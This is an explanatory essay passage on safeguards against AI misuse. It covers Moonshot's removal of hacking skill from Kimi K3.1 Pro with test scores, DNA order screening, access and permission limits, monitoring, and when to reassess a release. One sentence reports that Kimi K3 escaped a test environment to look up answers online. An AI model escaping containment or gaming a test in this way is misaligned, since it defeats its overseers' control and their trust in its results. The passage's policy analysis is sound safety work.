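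As Moonshot trained its model further, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. Moonshot removed both from the public version's training but kept ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions with and without the removal. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the results were:

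| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the earlier model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. If these scores were the chances of getting into a payment network, and nothing else changed, the removal would lower the chance of completing the attack by about a tenth.

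The effect was probably small because finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on a public test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that wanted to remove much more of the hacking skill might have to give up some of this coding ability, and would then have much less reason to publish the model.

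The ingredient was also easy to replace. Someone who needed stronger hacking skills could have used DeepSeek's model for the hacking and Kimi for other parts of the work. The removal didn't address propensity either. In August, the earlier Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up the answers online.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company argued that its model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. The removal may have mattered for Moonshot's stated aim, because without it the model would have outscored DeepSeek's on Moonshot's test.

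Independent tests confirm how much skill remained. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation.

When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google's framework similarly lets the company consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. This is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a skill that everyone can already get achieves little. But if every developer compares itself with the least careful one, the skills available to attackers can keep growing without any release looking like a large step. Comparing new models with earlier ones can reveal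 this growth, such as the rise from 33 to 81 per cent between two Kimi models.

### Screening orders for DNA

Screening is a better safeguard when it protects a physical step. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence generally needs manufactured DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. An AI system can help somebody choose what to order, but it can't turn the design into a physical molecule without equipment and chemicals.

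This makes DNA a much better ingredient to control than hacking skill. DNA matters for any route that starts from a sequence, and screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all. Screening also causes ordinary users little trouble, since most biologists never need the sequences it would flag. By contrast, removing biological knowledge from a model would make it worse for all of them.

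The most serious gap in screening is incomplete coverage. Suppose 95 per cent of suppliers screened every order perfectly. A customer who chose a supplier at random would have only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the check, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid it every time. Voluntary screening by most of the industry is therefore much weaker than it looks. Laboratories with their own machines for making DNA may not need to order it, so screening has to cover the machines too.

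AI may weaken screening over time, because screening works best when an order resembles a known dangerous sequence, and AI systems are getting better at designing new sequences. Suppliers may need to predict what a sequence would do as well as check it against a list. Screening also doesn't address chemical weapons or routes that start with a natural sample of a pathogen. Still, these gaps are easier to close than the gap in Moonshot's approach, because there are far fewer DNA suppliers than copies of a published model.

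### Limiting access and permissions

A developer can leave a dangerous skill in a model and restrict who may use it. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding security flaws and developing fixes. OpenAI offers it to trusted defenders and has trained it to stay within limits that researchers set. Restricting access lets a bank use the skill to repair its network without giving it to anonymous customers who might use it to attack one. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists access based on trust among the safeguards for a life sciences model.

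Vetting mainly screens out users with harmful aims. If an attacker takes over a trusted user's account, or the harmful aim comes from the model itself, limits on what the model can do matter more than limits on who can use it.

For an agent that runs a payment network, the operator could require a person to approve any change that would affect more than a small share of payments. It could also deny the agent access to the backup system, so that a mistake or an attack on the main network could not disable both. Both limits remove something the agent would need to cause a long national stoppage, without making it less skilled. Approval only helps if the person has time to think about each change, and an employee who has to approve 500 a day will probably approve the harmful one too.

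Monitoring can support these limits, but it requires more computing. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. That may be justified for a model that could attack well-protected systems but excessive for one that answers questions about recipes, which is another reason to identify the dangerous combinations first.

Governments can also limit access. In October 2026, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting AI tools for finding security flaws. Such rules are hard to apply to general-purpose models, since the same model may be used both to write a company's website and to look for security flaws.

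Once somebody publishes or steals a model's weights, the developer can no longer vet users, monitor them or limit their permissions. Every other limit on access therefore depends on protecting the weights. A company that plans to publish the weights has to assess the model as if no such limits existed.

### When to assess the system again

A decision to release a system depends on conditions that can change even when the system doesn't. The EU code requires developers to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for proceeding. For the payment attack, a developer might write that its model is acceptable because it has little knowledge of payment systems and no cheap model has more.

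Several kinds of event should prompt a new assessment:

- **New tools or permissions.** A model that could only answer questions may become able to carry out an attack when a company connects it to its network. More computing power for each task can have a similar effect. The EU code names both as reasons to update an assessment.
- **Better coordination between agents.** Agents may get a new way to share work or remember one another's results.
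- **A newly released model.** It may supply what the old one lacks, especially if its weights are public and it costs little to run.
- **A fallen barrier.** A DNA supplier might stop screening, equipment might become cheaper, or a website might make it easier to hire people without explaining why.
- **An incident or near miss.** An attack that almost worked may reveal a route that nobody had listed. It can also show that a safeguard is weaker than tests suggested.

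Google's formal test for repeating an assessment is narrower. Google reassesses a new version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better, and if this could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Monitoring after release can also lead Google to revise its judgement of the remaining risk. But a model that falls below every threshold may never get such a detailed judgement, even though someone else might later supply the missing part of a dangerous combination.

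This is a practical problem because new models arrive quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A developer whose case depends on a skill that only closed models have should expect to revisit that case within about four months.

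The EU code also requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models, usually at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same or a more capable model is about to replace it. Six months is a long time in this field, because at the rate AISI measured up to early 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that leading systems can complete grows by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. The exception for unchanged models is also risky when the danger comes from a combination, because the other half of the combination may have improved. The code separately requires developers to respond to events, which partly makes up for this if somebody is watching for them.

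A new assessment is most useful if the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a tool, tighten its checks on users or switch the model off. Moonshot can do none of this for the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to consider the tools, partner models and agent networks that are likely to appear while people are still using the model.
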